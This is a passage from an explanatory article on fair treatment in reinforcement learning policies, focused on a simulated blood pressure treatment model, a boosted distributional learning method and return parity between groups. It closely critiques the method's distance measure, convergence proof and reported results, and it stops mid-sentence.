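# Fair and comparable treatment of people by reinforcement learning policies, within and across protected groups

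## Learned policies, groups and the gaps between people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that produces rules for making a series of decisions. A program tries actions, in a simulation or in the world, or works from records of actions that people took, and adjusts its rule to earn as much reward as possible over time. The finished rule, called a policy, maps a person's current state to an action or to probabilities of actions. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that pick job applicants for interview and allocate vaccines, and medical researchers have trained policies for sepsis, mechanical ventilation and chronic disease. In chronic disease, the policy is applied to the same person year after year, so small differences in what two people receive can add up.

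Whether such differences are unfair depends partly on which people are compared. A doctor may compare patients in the same clinical category, such as those at high risk of a heart attack. A regulator is more likely to compare people who differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age for which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. A comparison group is a set of people among whom a fairness rule requires similar treatment or similar outcomes.

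American anti-discrimination law contains two tests that can conflict. In *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms*, Zhang and Liu (2020) define disparate treatment as a decision that relies on an attribute such as race or gender, and disparate impact as outcomes that disproportionately benefit one group. A prescribing rule that ignores race avoids disparate treatment but can still leave one racial group in worse health.

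### Yearly blood pressure treatment as a decision process

The standard mathematical model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and usually a discount factor. In *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Marrero (2026) built an MDP for the about 16.7 million Black and White Americans aged 50 to 54 who had never had a heart attack or stroke. Each year the policy sets the patient's blood pressure treatment, and the process ends when the patient dies.

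The state is everything the policy can take into account about the patient that year. Here it includes age, sex, race, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and one of ten health conditions, which range from "healthy" through "survived a stroke this year" to "dead". The action is a treatment intensity, from no drugs to five, each at a half or a standard dose. With n drugs there are n + 1 ways to divide them between half and standard doses, so there are 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 possible actions.

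Transition probabilities give the chance of each state next year, given this year's state and action. In the model, one drug at a standard dose lowers systolic pressure (the upper reading) by 5.5 mm Hg, and cuts the risk of a heart attack by 13% and of a stroke by 21%. The reward for a year is a weight for the patient's quality of life, minus 0.002 per standard dose for the burden of the drugs. Rewards therefore add up to quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health.

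Under the Markov assumption, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the person got there (*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, 2023). A stroke six years ago can affect next year's risk only if the state still records it, which is why the health conditions include a history of stroke and of heart attack.

The discount factor, γ, sets how much a future reward counts today: a reward t years ahead counts γ^t times its face value. Chen and Marrero use 0.97, so a healthy year ten years from now counts as about 0.74 of a healthy year now. The return is the discounted total:

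Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is this year's reward, r₁ next year's, and so on. Since nobody knows in advance who will have a stroke, Z is a random quantity. Most reinforcement learning works with its average. The action value Q(s, a) is the return a person can expect on average after action a in state s, if the policy governs every later decision; Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, contrast it with simpler problems that have only one state, where an action has no later consequences to count. Once a program has good estimates of Q, the best action in each state is the one with the highest value.

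Two regimens can have the same Q-value but different return distributions, meaning the possible returns and their probabilities. For example, both may average 8 QALYs over ten years, with one yielding 8 almost certainly and the other yielding 10 or 6 with equal probability. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution. It uses the fact that the return Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′), this year's reward plus the discounted return from next year's state s′ and action a′. Q is the average of Z.

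A wide return distribution for one patient reflects uncertainty about her own future, whereas a difference between her distribution and another patient's is a difference in their prospects. Most fairness rules are about differences in prospects.

The reward also may not measure what is good for the person affected by the policy. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a bank wants repayments while its applicants want loans, and they use separate reward functions for the bank's objective and for the fairness comparison. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* raises the same problem for repeat borrowers, since a default costs the applicant and the lender different amounts. In the blood pressure model, the policy's objective and the patient's interest coincide by design, so a gap in return is also a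 gap in health.

### Why repeated decisions differ from single ones

Much of the research on algorithmic fairness developed around classification, where a program makes one prediction per person and a rule compares the results across groups. Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in each group. Equality of opportunity requires the same acceptance rate across groups among people who would succeed. Both rules can be checked with data from a single point in time, and neither accounts for how the decision later affects the person.

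In an MDP, each action affects the next state. A patient who gets too little treatment at 52 is more likely to have a stroke at 53, and in Chen and Marrero's model a first event raises the odds of another. An early difference in prescribing can therefore create a gap in health that keeps widening long after the prescriptions have become equal. The same mechanism can narrow the gap if a policy treats high-risk patients intensively before their first event.

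*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a single round of lending in which a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it. If the gain is 1 point and the loss is 2, a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying loses 0.2 points on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2). A bank that lends to more people like her to equalise acceptance rates therefore lowers her group's average score. The paper proves that demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the score distributions and the size of the gains and losses. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers the group's average score, though it may raise it less than a fairness rule would.

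The gap between groups can change over many rounds of decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) defines it as |Δₜ| = |μₜ¹ − μₜ⁰|, the difference between two groups' expected utilities at time t, and cites an earlier finding that fairness in each round does not guarantee a small gap in the long run. Gaps can also arise between groups that start out equal and face fair, merit-based selection. In the model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), competition for scarce places magnifies small chance leads, which parents then pass on to their children. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) finds that simple policies that invest in raising people's scores can eliminate long-run gaps with little loss to the decision-maker. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows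 that a policy that looks like a good compromise on old data can turn out worse than a fairer one, including for the decision-maker, once both have changed the population.

These models are simplified, mostly with one score per person and a yes-or-no decision, and not all of their mechanisms carry over to medicine. The blood pressure model has no scarcity, because prescribing to one patient leaves no less for another. The persistence of states does carry over. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes a feedback loop that also carries over, in which a group that gets fewer resources shows less benefit in the records, and the records then seem to justify giving it less.

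### One policy or several

A policy shared by the whole population can still give people different actions, because the action depends on each person's state. If the state includes race, the policy may prescribe different treatments for two patients who are otherwise identical. Satija and colleagues include the protected attribute as a part of the state that never changes, so what is formally one policy can in practice contain a separate rule for each group.

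Other researchers explicitly define a separate policy for each group. In *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021) give each group its own MDP and policy. The groups share the same states and actions, but may differ in where their members start, how they respond and what rewards they get. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also keeps the rewards the same across groups, so only the starting states and transitions can vary. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) uses group-dependent policies for generality, but its technique also works with a single policy for all groups.

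Chen and Marrero (2026) model each patient as a separate MDP, with that patient's own transition probabilities and rewards, and learn a policy for each. In an earlier study, *Fair Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they trained one neural network on patients from every group.

With a separate policy for each group, a designer can offset differences in how groups respond to a drug, but people are then treated differently because of their group. Liu and colleagues note that group-specific lending thresholds may face legal challenges for this reason. A common policy that leaves out the protected attribute avoids that objection but gives the designer fewer ways to correct an unequal result.

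Two groups can still get different average returns when they follow the same policy. Chi and colleagues proved an upper bound on this gap that depends on how much the groups differ in their rewards, their policies, and how often their members occupy each state. If the rewards and policies are the same, only the difference in state occupancy remains. Their simplest example has two states, one that gives a reward in every period and one that gives none, with no way to move between them. If one group starts in the rewarding state and the other does not, no pair of policies can close the gap. Satija and colleagues give a less extreme example, a grid on which circles and diamonds start equally far from a goal. The circles move exactly as the policy directs, but the diamonds' moves are partly random, so the diamonds take longer to reach the goal.

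### Estimating a policy's effects from old records

It would be irresponsible to put thousands of patients on an untested policy just to measure its returns. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates how a new policy would perform from data collected under a different one, typically doctors' ordinary practice. One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would have done. If the new policy would prescribe a second drug with probability 0.8 where doctors did so with probability 0.2, a year in which the patient got that drug gets four times the weight. Ten such years multiply to a weight of about a million (4¹⁰), so a handful of patients can dominate the estimate. Another method fits a model of how patients respond and simulates the new policy in it. Its estimates vary less, but they are wrong if the model is wrong. Doubly robust estimators combine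 the two methods. Zhao warns that agreement between estimators does not prove them right, because they share assumptions, most importantly that the records capture why doctors chose the treatments they did.

### Three gaps among four people

Suppose a policy treats four people for ten years, two in group A and two in group B, and gives them all the same drug at the same dose. Their average returns, in QALYs, are as follows.

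| Person | Group | Treatment | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | one standard dose | 9 |
| A2 | A | one standard dose | 7 |
| B1 | B | one standard dose | 6 |
| B2 | B | one standard dose | 6 |

The between-group gap is the difference in average return, which is 2 QALYs because A averages 8 and B averages 6. The within-group gap is the difference in return between people in the same group, which is 2 QALYs in A and 0 in B. Neither gap determines the other. If A1 and A2 got 10 and 6 instead, A's average would still be 8 and the between-group gap would still be 2, but the gap within A would double to 4.

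The action gap, which is the difference between groups in how often the policy assigns a given treatment, is zero here. The policy therefore meets the standard of action fairness, which compares how it treats each group. It does not meet the standard of outcome fairness, which compares what happens to people, because B loses two years of healthy life per person. B's members may have started with a higher risk, or the drug may work less well for them. To bring B up to A's average, the policy might have to give B more treatment, which would open an action gap. Zhao points out that equality of action, of opportunity, of benefit and of health outcome imply different policies, especially when resources are scarce.

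Gaps of this size also appear in simulations of real populations. In Chen and Marrero's 2025 study, which simulated three groups over ten years without discounting, the maximum return was 10 QALYs. A policy with no fairness penalty gave the groups average returns of 9.74, 7.93 and 5.11, so the pairwise gaps averaged 3.09. Their 2026 study compared patients within risk groups. Under standard distributional learning, the gap between the best-off and worst-off patients was 2.60 QALYs in the low-risk group, 2.17 in the intermediate group and 2.72 in the high-risk group.

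The absolute returns in the 2026 study warrant caution. The best-off low-risk patient has a return of 32.35, which would take roughly 115 more years of full health at a discount factor of 0.97 and no more than 1 QALY a year. The differences are safer to read as comparisons within one model than as forecasts for actual patients.

Four views of fairness address these gaps. Within-group comparability, a form of individual fairness, requires similar return distributions for people in the same comparison group, whereas return parity requires equal or nearly equal average returns across groups. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if their protected attribute had been different. The no-harm condition forbids closing a gap by making any group or person worse off. Supporters of these views disagree about who counts as comparable, whether equality between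 groups ensures fair treatment of the individuals in them, how much fairness reduces returns, and whether anyone can measure fairness before a policy goes into use.

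## The view that similar people should get similar outcomes

In the four-person example, A1 and A2 belong to the same group and take the same drug, yet A1 can expect 9 QALYs and A2 only 7. Without mentioning race or sex, A2 could object that the two of them are alike. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) turned this kind of objection into a mathematical condition called individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar with respect to a task get similar decisions. They were dissatisfied with statistical parity (also called demographic parity) because a decision-maker can satisfy it and still treat individuals badly. For example, a bank could offer loans to the same share of each racial group but deliberately pick the least creditworthy applicants from the minority. The resulting defaults would then seem to justify refusing that minority in future.

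### A distance between people

The condition involves two functions. The decision rule M gives each person x a probability distribution over the possible decisions, written M(x). The function d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose of the task, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are very dissimilar. The rule is fair if every pair of people satisfies

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

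where D is a distance between distributions of decisions. For a yes-or-no decision, a simple choice of D is the difference in the probability of a yes. If d(x, y) = 0.1 and a bank approves x with probability 0.7, it must approve y with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

The probabilities are essential because a rule that gives only definite answers may have to give everyone the same one. Under such a rule, D is either 0 or 1, so any two people less than 1 apart must get the same answer. A chain of such pairs can link the whole population, even when the people at its ends are far apart.

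A rule that treats everyone identically always meets the condition, even if it is useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore add a loss function, which measures how bad each decision is for the decision-maker, and look for the fair rule with the lowest expected loss. Finding that rule is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

The condition is only as good as the distance d, and there is no agreed way to obtain d. Dwork and colleagues want a regulator or civil rights organisation to set it publicly and keep refining it, but they admit that justifying the assumption that such a distance is available is among the most challenging parts of their framework. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) questions what "similar" means and mentions an alternative in which a human arbiter helps supply the comparisons. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded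 Awareness* (2018) points out that a program that learns d only from a sample of pairs cannot guarantee fairness for every pair. The paper also loosens the condition by a small tolerance, τ.

Even a perfect distance would not settle how to treat people who are dissimilar. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links individual fairness to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency, but objects that the condition compares only similar people. If d(x, y) = 1, the condition places no limit on how differently x and y are treated.

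Medicine already has informal versions of the similarity measure d. Dwork and colleagues describe a cardiology project, AALIM, that shows a physician what other physicians concluded about similar patients, so that people with similar health characteristics receive similar treatment. This is a standard of action fairness, which would be met if A1 and A2 got the same prescription, whatever happened to them afterwards. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) cites work that extends individual fairness to online learning and bandit problems, in which a program makes many decisions in turn. Where each decision also changes the person's state, a designer can also compare the outcomes people can expect over their whole lives.

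### Boosting the worst-off towards the best-off

Chen and Marrero's boosted distributional reinforcement learning aims for comparable outcomes within each group. It defines similarity by group membership instead of a distance between people, so it treats any two patients in the same group as comparable and never compares patients from different groups.

Chen and Marrero form the groups using k-means clustering, a standard method for grouping people with similar measurements. They cluster people on baseline features, such as demographic information, blood pressure and diabetes status. They use three groups, at low, intermediate and high risk, because a fourth would make the groups only slightly more uniform. Using different features would produce different groups and therefore change the comparisons.

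Next they train a standard distributional learner for each patient, with no fairness penalty. In each group, the patient with the highest average return becomes the reference, and her return distribution, Z*, becomes the target for the others. The reference patient keeps her policy from this stage.

The main training then works on the other patients' return distributions. A neural network represents each distribution as probabilities, p₁ to p_D, on a fixed grid of D possible returns with equal spacing Δz. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced this grid method. For each simulated year, the program takes the next state's distribution, discounts its returns, adds this year's reward and spreads the result over the grid. This gives the target probabilities, m₁ to m_D, that the network should have predicted.

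In each round, the program draws a batch of state-action pairs and finds the two patients in the group, i and j, whose return distributions differ most over that batch. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

L = Σ₍s,a₎ [ −Σ_d (m_dⁱ log p_dⁱ + m_dʲ log p_dʲ) + λ · distance(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) ]

The part with the logarithms is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets, so it pushes the network towards accurate predictions. The last part is the fairness penalty, which is zero when λ = 0. A larger λ puts more weight on bringing the two distributions together, even if the predictions become less accurate.

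This penalty has no direction. The program can reduce it by lowering the better-off patient's distribution as well as by raising the worse-off patient's. Chen and Marrero therefore add a projection step after each update, which compares every patient in the group with the reference. Let Z be a patient's distribution before the update and Z′ the distribution after it. If Z′ is within a tolerance ε of Z*, the program keeps it. If not, the program looks for a mixture αZ + (1 − α)Z′ that is within ε of Z*, and takes the one closest to Z′. If no such mixture exists, it falls back on

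ρZ + (1 − ρ)Z*

With ρ = 0.9, the fallback replaces a tenth of the patient's old distribution with the reference's. If the patient's estimated average is 17 QALYs and the reference's is 19.8, the patient's new average is 0.9 × 17 + 0.1 × 19.8 = 17.28. After training, the policy gives each patient the treatment with the highest average return under these adjusted distributions.

Chen and Marrero prove that the procedure converges. If dₜ is the distance between a patient's distribution and the reference's after t steps, then

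dₜ₊₁ ≤ max{dₜ, ε}

so an estimate outside the tolerance never moves further away, and one inside it stays inside. The fallback also guarantees progress. According to the proof in their appendix, each use multiplies the distance by at most √ρ, which is about 0.95 when ρ = 0.9. Starting from a distance of 0.6, no more than 78 fallback steps would bring an estimate within 0.01 of the reference.

The proof relies on the fact that mixing some of Z* into a distribution brings it closer to Z*. It does not use the patient's own transition probabilities or rewards, so it would also hold for a reference that the patient could never match. The theorem is about distances between estimates, not what happens to the patient, so it does not support Chen and Marrero's interpretation of the result as a guarantee that an update never makes a patient's outcomes worse.

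### The distance the algorithm actually uses

Chen and Marrero call the distance in their penalty the 2-Wasserstein distance, but the formula they give is for the Cramér distance. Both compare two distributions through their cumulative distribution functions, F and G, where F(z) is the probability of a return of z or less. The Wasserstein distance compares the returns at each percentile:

W₂ = ( ∫₀¹ [F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)]² du )^½

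The Cramér distance compares the probabilities at each return:

ℓ₂ = ( ∫ [F(z) − G(z)]² dz )^½

On an evenly spaced grid, the Cramér distance becomes the square root of Σ [F(z_d) − G(z_d)]² Δz. Chen and Marrero's loss uses this formula, which is a special case of the one in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019). Summing absolute differences instead of squares would give the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two curves, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) illustrates. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) points out that the two distances differ when squares are used.

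Suppose one patient is certain to get 10 QALYs and another is certain to get 18. At every percentile their returns differ by 8, so the Wasserstein distance is 8. Their cumulative probabilities differ by 1 everywhere between 10 and 18, so the Cramér distance is √8, or about 2.8. If the second patient got 10.25 instead, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.25 and the Cramér distance 0.5.

Switching between the two distances can also change which patient is further from the reference. Suppose the reference patient is certain to get 10 QALYs. A second patient is certain to get 8, and a third has a 70% chance of 10 and a 30% chance of 0, for an average of 7.

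| Patient | Average return | Wasserstein distance from reference | Cramér distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to get 8 | 8 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 70% chance of 10, 30% chance of 0 | 7 | 5.48 | 0.95 |

The patient who may lose everything is much further from the reference by the Wasserstein distance but closer by the Cramér distance, even though her average is lower and her risk is far greater. This is a drawback of the Cramér distance for a method meant to protect patients from bad outcomes.

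The meaning of the tolerance ε also depends on the distance used. Chen and Marrero set ε to 0.01. Under the Wasserstein distance, average returns can then differ by at most 0.01 QALYs. Under the Cramér distance, two certain returns could differ by at most 0.0001 QALYs, about an hour of healthy life, but two uncertain returns between 0 and 33 QALYs could have averages as much as 0.06 apart. The formula in the appendix uses (Δz)² where the loss uses Δz, so ε means something different again there unless the grid points are exactly 1 QALY apart.

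Still, the Cramér distance is a defensible choice. Bellemare and colleagues prove that a program learning from samples in small steps can settle on the wrong answer if it minimises the Wasserstein distance, and that the squared Cramér distance avoids this problem. Their result does not carry over directly to Chen and Marrero, who use the square root and compare two learned distributions instead of a learned one with a sample. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, show that the step that spreads a distribution over the grid is a projection in the Cramér sense. They also show that learning to evaluate a fixed policy on a grid is guaranteed to shrink errors measured by the Cramér distance, but not those measured by the 2-Wasserstein distance.

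Chen and Marrero's convergence result still holds after the substitution. Mixing in the reference multiplies the Cramér distance by exactly ρ, the factor in their main text. The √ρ in their appendix is the bound for the true Wasserstein distance. With ρ instead of √ρ, the 78 steps become 39. Their fast method of finding α depends on the Cramér formula, because the cumulative distribution of a mixture is the mixture of the cumulative distributions, which makes the squared Cramér distance quadratic in α.

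### Results for simulated blood pressure patients

The patients in the blood pressure model come from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey for 2009 to 2016. For each patient, Chen and Marrero generated 42 simulated histories with a policy that usually chose the treatment their model rated best and occasionally a random one. The algorithm learned from these histories alone, without access to the model. In the base case, λ was 0.1, ε was 0.01 and ρ was 0.9.

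The table gives the discounted QALYs of the best-off, median and worst-off patient in each group, without the penalty and with boosting.

| Risk group | Patient | No penalty | Boosted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Best-off | 32.35 | 32.35 | 0 |
| Low | Median | 31.62 | 32.19 | +0.57 |
| Low | Worst-off | 29.75 | 31.82 | +2.07 |
| Intermediate | Best-off | 26.63 | 26.63 | 0 |
| Intermediate | Median | 26.08 | 26.35 | +0.27 |
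| Intermediate | Worst-off | 24.46 | 26.26 | +1.80 |
| High | Best-off | 19.78 | 19.78 | 0 |
| High | Median | 18.64 | 19.63 | +0.99 |
| High | Worst-off | 17.06 | 19.37 | +2.31 |

The gap between the best-off and worst-off patients fell from more than 2 QALYs in every group to 0.53 in the low-risk group, 0.37 in the intermediate group and 0.41 in the high-risk group. All of the reduction came from improving outcomes for the worst-off patients. Treatment became milder in the low-risk group, moderate in the intermediate group and slightly more aggressive in the high-risk group. In the high-risk group, the largest distance between any two patients' return distributions fell from about 0.6 to less than 0.1 during training, mostly in the first 10,000 episodes.

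Boosting also beat two older methods that learn only average returns. The worst-off high-risk patient got 14.92 QALYs under a deep Q-network, which estimates averages with a neural network, and 11.98 under Q-learning, the basic method it derives from. These comparisons are weak evidence about the value of learning whole distributions, because Lyle and colleagues prove that when a program stores a separate estimate for every state and action, the standard distributional methods arrive at the same averages as their ordinary counterparts and so choose the same actions. Any difference must come from something else, such as the neural network or the way the researchers trained and tuned each method.

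Some returns outside the low-risk group are also implausibly high. Someone who lived forever in perfect health would have a return of 1/(1 − 0.97) = 33.3, and the best-off low-risk patient gets 97% of that. It would take about 53 years of full health to reach the highest return in the intermediate group, and about 30 years to reach the highest in the high-risk group. Someone in their early fifties could plausibly live another 30 years, but 30 years of full health would be unusual for someone at high risk.

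### Whether the best-off patient loses anything

Chen and Marrero describe boosting as a form of fairness that cannot harm the best-performing patients. The zeros in the table follow from the design, and so are not independent evidence for this claim, because the reference patient keeps her unpenalised policy. For the same reason, her return should stay the same when the later training settings change.

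In the sensitivity analysis, Chen and Marrero reran the algorithm six times, changing ε, ρ or α in turn. In every run, the best-off patient got a lower return than she did without the penalty.

| Risk group | Best-off, no penalty | Best-off, six reruns | Worst-off, no penalty | Worst-off, six reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32.35 | 31.64 to 32.19 | 29.75 | 30.77 to 31.25 |
| Intermediate | 26.63 | 25.82 to 26.46 | 24.46 | 25.05 to 25.91 |
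| High | 19.78 | 18.84 to 19.34 | 17.06 | 18.12 to 18.87 |

One explanation is that the reruns trained the reference patient's policy from scratch and that training is noisy. In that case, chance alone can change a result by as much as 0.94 QALYs, a lot compared with gains of around 2. Another possibility is that the reference patient does not keep her old policy in these runs, in which case boosting can harm her. The runs may also depart from the published algorithm in how they set α. The algorithm is supposed to calculate α at each update, but the sensitivity analysis fixes it at 0.02, 0.05 or 0.10.

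The gain for the worst-off patient is more robust. It appears in every rerun and is at least 1.02 QALYs in the low-risk group, 0.59 in the intermediate group and 1.06 in the high-risk group. All 54 figures from the reruns, which cover the best-off, median and worst-off patients, are below the corresponding base-case figures. This suggests that Chen and Marrero chose the base settings because they worked best in this simulation, or that the base run was lucky. The gains from the reruns are therefore the safer estimate of what boosting achieves in this model.

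### Large penalties and other distances

Chen and Marrero report that moderate values of λ raise the returns of median and worst-off patients, but with excessive values the penalty outweighs the return and everyone's health suffers. In runs with a different distance, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 shrank the gap between the best-off and worst-off high-risk patients from 1.83 QALYs to 0.25, but all of these patients did much worse. The best-off patient's return fell from 17.96 to 13.62 and the worst-off patient's from 16.13 to 13.37.

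Chen and Marrero made these runs to test their choice of distance. The KL divergence depends on the ratio of the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome. If one patient's returns are all near 10 QALYs and another's are all near 18, the distributions do not overlap and the divergence is infinite. A related measure, the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, stays finite but reaches the same maximum whether such distributions are 1 QALY apart or 8, so the program cannot use it to work out how to bring them together. The Wasserstein and Cramér distances both shrink as the distributions approach each other. Bellemare and colleagues make a similar criticism of the KL divergence, that it ignores how close two outcomes are.

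The argument is sound, but the experiment is a poor test of it. With λ = 0 there is no penalty, so the choice of distance cannot matter and all versions should match the unpenalised baseline, but in the low-risk group they are far from it.

| Version | λ | Best-off | Median | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised baseline | 0 | 32.35 | 31.62 | 29.75 |
| KL | 0 | 28.69 | 26.97 | 26.37 |
| JS | 0 | 29.04 | 27.05 | 26.02 |
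| KL | 0.1 | 27.95 | 27.01 | 26.49 |
| JS | 0.1 | 28.34 | 27.46 | 26.90 |
| Boosted, base case | 0.1 | 32.35 | 32.19 | 31.82 |

At λ = 0.1, the worst-off patient gets 5.33 fewer QALYs with the KL divergence than with the base-case distance. But she was already 3.38 below the baseline at λ = 0, where the penalty has no effect, so something else must differ between the runs. The projection step does not depend on λ, so it may have used the KL or JS divergence even when the penalty was off. Chen and Marrero also mention that these divergences required aggressive gradient clipping, which limits how far each update can change the network and may have slowed learning in general. A fair comparison would start all versions from the same results at λ = 0.

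### Estimated returns and actual health

The projection step changes only the program's estimate of a patient's returns, so it can improve her health only by leading the policy to choose better treatments for her.

With only 42 simulated histories per patient, spread over many states and 21 treatments, the program has little evidence about most of its options. A patient who responds to drugs much as the reference patient does can sometimes benefit from the reference patient's estimates, if those are more accurate. No constraint can raise the best return a patient could attain, so any real gain has to come from correcting mistakes that the unpenalised policy makes for lack of evidence.

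Suppose the program has correctly estimated the returns of two treatments for a patient and for her group's reference. If the patient responds differently, the same step can harm her.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Reference | 9.0 | 9.5 |

The patient should get A and the reference should get B. With ρ = 0.9, four fallback steps reduce the weight on the patient's own figures to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Unless new evidence corrects her estimates, they become 8.34 for A and 8.38 for B, so the policy switches her to B. Her estimated return rises from 8.0 to 8.38 QALYs and her estimated gap with the reference narrows from 1.5 to 1.1, but her actual return falls to 7.8 and the actual gap widens to 1.7.

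Chen and Marrero's choice of reference adds to the problem. They pick the patient with the highest estimated average return, which is likely to be an overestimate when the estimates contain errors. The algorithm may then pull the whole group towards a return that nobody in it can achieve.

Running each patient's final policy in her own simulation and comparing the result with the learned estimate would show which of these effects dominates. It is unclear whether Chen and Marrero did this. Their appendix describes the reported policy value as the average over 55,000 simulated trajectories, which suggests that the QALYs in their tables are simulated outcomes. But their main evidence that return distributions converge is a set of plots of the two most different patients in each group, and these plots show learned distributions. They acknowledge that the algorithm enforces its constraints on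 learned distributions, and that estimation errors remain a practical problem when there are few trajectories. They also say that their theory links the learned constraints to true outcomes, but the convergence theorem compares estimates only with the reference estimate.

Two features are hard to explain if the results measure simulated health. One is the best-off low-risk patient's return of 32.35 QALYs, which implies about 116 years of full health. No 50-year-old in the model could expect that, because patients die of heart attacks, strokes and other causes at rates based on national statistics. A learned estimate, however, can drift to any value on the grid.

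The other is the gain of 2.07 QALYs for the worst-off patient in the low-risk group, where treatment became milder. In this model, the only benefit of milder treatment is a smaller drug burden. Even five drugs at standard doses reduce QALYs by only 0.01 a year, or 0.33 in total with discounting if the patient lived forever. Stopping all treatment could therefore add at most 0.33 QALYs, and it would also raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes. To produce a gain six times that size, the policy would have to increase treatment in the years when treatment prevents the most harm, while reducing it overall. Chen and Marrero do not report whether it did, and their tables include no standard errors. Much of the low-risk group's improvement may therefore come from errors in the estimates rather than from better simulated health.

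## The view that groups should do equally well on average

Boosting compares patients only with others in the same risk group, so it can succeed completely and still leave the groups far apart. After boosting, the median high-risk patient had a return of 19.63 QALYs and the median low-risk patient had 32.19. Return parity limits gaps between groups. Chi and colleagues define it as

|J_A − J_B| ≤ ε

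where J_A and J_B are the average returns of groups A and B, and ε is the largest difference the designer will tolerate. Each average covers the different states in which a group's members start as well as the chance events that follow. In the four-person example, J_A is 8 and J_B is 6, so the policy satisfies return parity only if ε is at least 2 QALYs. With more than two groups, the condition applies to every pair.

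A return is a total over time, so two groups can have equal returns even if one falls behind in some years and catches up in others. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* instead requires fairness between groups at every time step. Return parity also compares how well groups do, whereas *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) compares the average gain in qualification that a policy brings to each group. If a policy raises group A's average qualification from 8 to 9 and group B's from 6 to 7, the gains are equal but B is still 2 points behind.

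### The case for comparing outcomes

A prescription matters to a patient mainly because it affects whether she has a stroke, and two groups can get the same prescriptions but have strokes at different rates. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, give the example of a government training programme that admits two groups at equal rates. If people in one group have relatives to care for, unstable finances or no transport, fewer of them will finish the course and find work. In data from a real programme, one demographic group was nearly 20% less likely than another to secure an internship. The same can happen in car insurance. Two customers with the same risk label pay the same premium, so an audit of the labels and premiums would find nothing wrong, but the insurer may approve claims from one customer's group less often or pay them later.

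A critic could answer that the training programme did not cause the lack of transport and has no duty to make up for it. That answer is weaker when the same policy makes decisions about a person for decades, because the policy can help cause her disadvantage. If it undertreats a patient at 52 and she is at high risk at 60 as a result, a rule that checks only whether she now gets the same drugs as other high-risk patients will miss the earlier mistake.

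A more practical difficulty is that a designer can influence outcomes only through the choice of actions, which may not be enough to equalise them. Bian and colleagues derive conditions under which a policy can equalise outcomes between people who differ only in a protected attribute, and these require the attribute to have no more than a moderate effect. Suppose two treatments give group A an average of 6 or 9 QALYs and group B 5 or 7. By mixing the treatments within each group, a policy can give A any average from 6 to 9 and B any from 5 to 7, so it can equalise them anywhere from 6 to 7. If the treatments gave A 8 or 9 instead, no mixture could equalise the averages, because B's cannot exceed 7.

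### Constraints in a known decision process

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, finding the best policy that satisfies return parity is a standard optimisation problem. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) showed how to set it up in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*. They call return parity "demographic parity", as Satija and colleagues later did, although in classification that term means equal acceptance rates.

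Wen and colleagues use the example of a bank that repeatedly decides whether to lend to the same applicants. The bank's reward is its expected profit minus a penalty for risk, and an applicant's reward is 1 if she gets the loan and 0 otherwise. The state records what the bank has learned about her as two numbers, α and β. The bank estimates her chance of repaying as α/(α + β). A repayment adds 1 to α and a default adds 1 to β. A refusal adds τ to β, because they assume that people who cannot borrow become less able to repay later. With α = 6, β = 4 and τ = 1, one refusal lowers the estimate from 60% to about 55%, which makes another refusal more likely.

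This feedback makes the problem hard to solve in terms of the policy itself, because changing an action in one state changes how often people reach all the others. Wen and colleagues avoid the difficulty by solving for x(s, a), the discounted share of time that people spend in state s taking action a. The problem becomes

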